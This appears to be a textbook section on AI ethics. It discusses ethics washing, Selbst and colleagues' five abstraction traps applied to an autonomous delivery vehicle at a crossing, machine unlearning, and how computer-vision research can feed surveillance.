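Critics use the term *ethics washing* for ethical language that improves an organisation's reputation or wards off regulation while its conduct stays the same. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused the European Commission's expert group on AI, of which he was a member, of ethics washing. His task was to help draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as weapons that kill autonomously. He reported that pressure from industry led to the phrase being replaced with "critical concerns" in the final guidelines.

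The test at the beginning of this section can detect some ethics washing, because a requirement that changes nothing about the work is a warning sign. But it would miss, for example, a company that funded excellent research on fairness, defined the problem carefully, and consulted the right people, but never used the results in its products. To detect this, an outsider would have to compare the research with the products, as Ahmed and colleagues did with patents.

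### Problems made solvable

Andrew Selbst and colleagues raised a different objection in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), arguing that even sincere researchers can go wrong by reducing a social problem to one their methods can solve. They described five traps, and the developer of the delivery vehicle could fall into any of them.

| Trap | Mistake | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
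| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that matters | The model covers brakes and cameras, but not the delivery targets that push operators to raise the speed |
| Portability | Moving a solution to a place it does not fit | Engineers set the braking threshold in one city and use it in another where people cross differently |
| Formalism | Treating a formula as the full meaning of a social idea | A fixed braking limit stands in for "reasonable care" |
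| Ripple effect | Ignoring how people respond to the technology | Pedestrians learn that the vehicles stop and step out later |
| Solutionism | Overlooking answers that need no new technology | Nobody considers a lower speed limit or a raised crossing |

The ripple effect can invalidate a calculation that was correct when engineers made it. If pedestrians become bolder, the accelerated tests in section 7 will use an outdated figure for how often people step out late, even though the vehicle has not changed.

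A simple calculation supports the warning about solutionism. With a half-second delay, the vehicle needs 12 m to stop from 8 m/s, but only about 5.6 m from 5 m/s. A town council could achieve that improvement with a speed limit, which would also help when detection is late. The formula used to design the controller also supports the lower limit, so mathematics does not have to lead to a technical remedy. A programme that funds only people who build controllers is risky because they have little reason to propose a speed limit.

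### New fields and tools with many uses

Defenders of ethically motivated research can point to fields that researchers had neglected while pursuing performance. *Machine unlearning*, for example, tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. It gained much of its importance from people's legal right to have their data erased, since a developer interested only in accuracy would normally keep the data. Zero-knowledge audits and transparency levels for bystanders have a similar origin. In each case, the ethical requirement gave researchers a new measure of success.

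This is good evidence against the claim that ethical language never changes research, but it is a weaker answer to Selbst and colleagues, since a new field can settle on a narrow version of its problem like an old one. For example, a company might perfectly delete a person's photographs from a model but have had no right to collect them in the first place.

Another reply is that basic tools serve many ends, so nobody should expect every theorem to reflect a moral purpose. Lyapunov published his theory of stability in 1892, long before anyone applied it to a learned controller. The history of Safeguarded AI also fits this view, since its mathematics outlasted its original aim. A funder who required every project to name a social benefit in advance might have rejected some methods that safety now depends on.

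A tool with many uses can also be used for harm. In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (2025), Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and colleagues traced links between computer-vision papers and later patents. The number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance was five times as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s. They also found that researchers often referred to people as "objects", which hid that the methods were aimed at human beings. A network that detects a pedestrian so that a vehicle can brake can also help someone follow that person across a city. A proof that the network detects people reliably would be equally valid for both uses.
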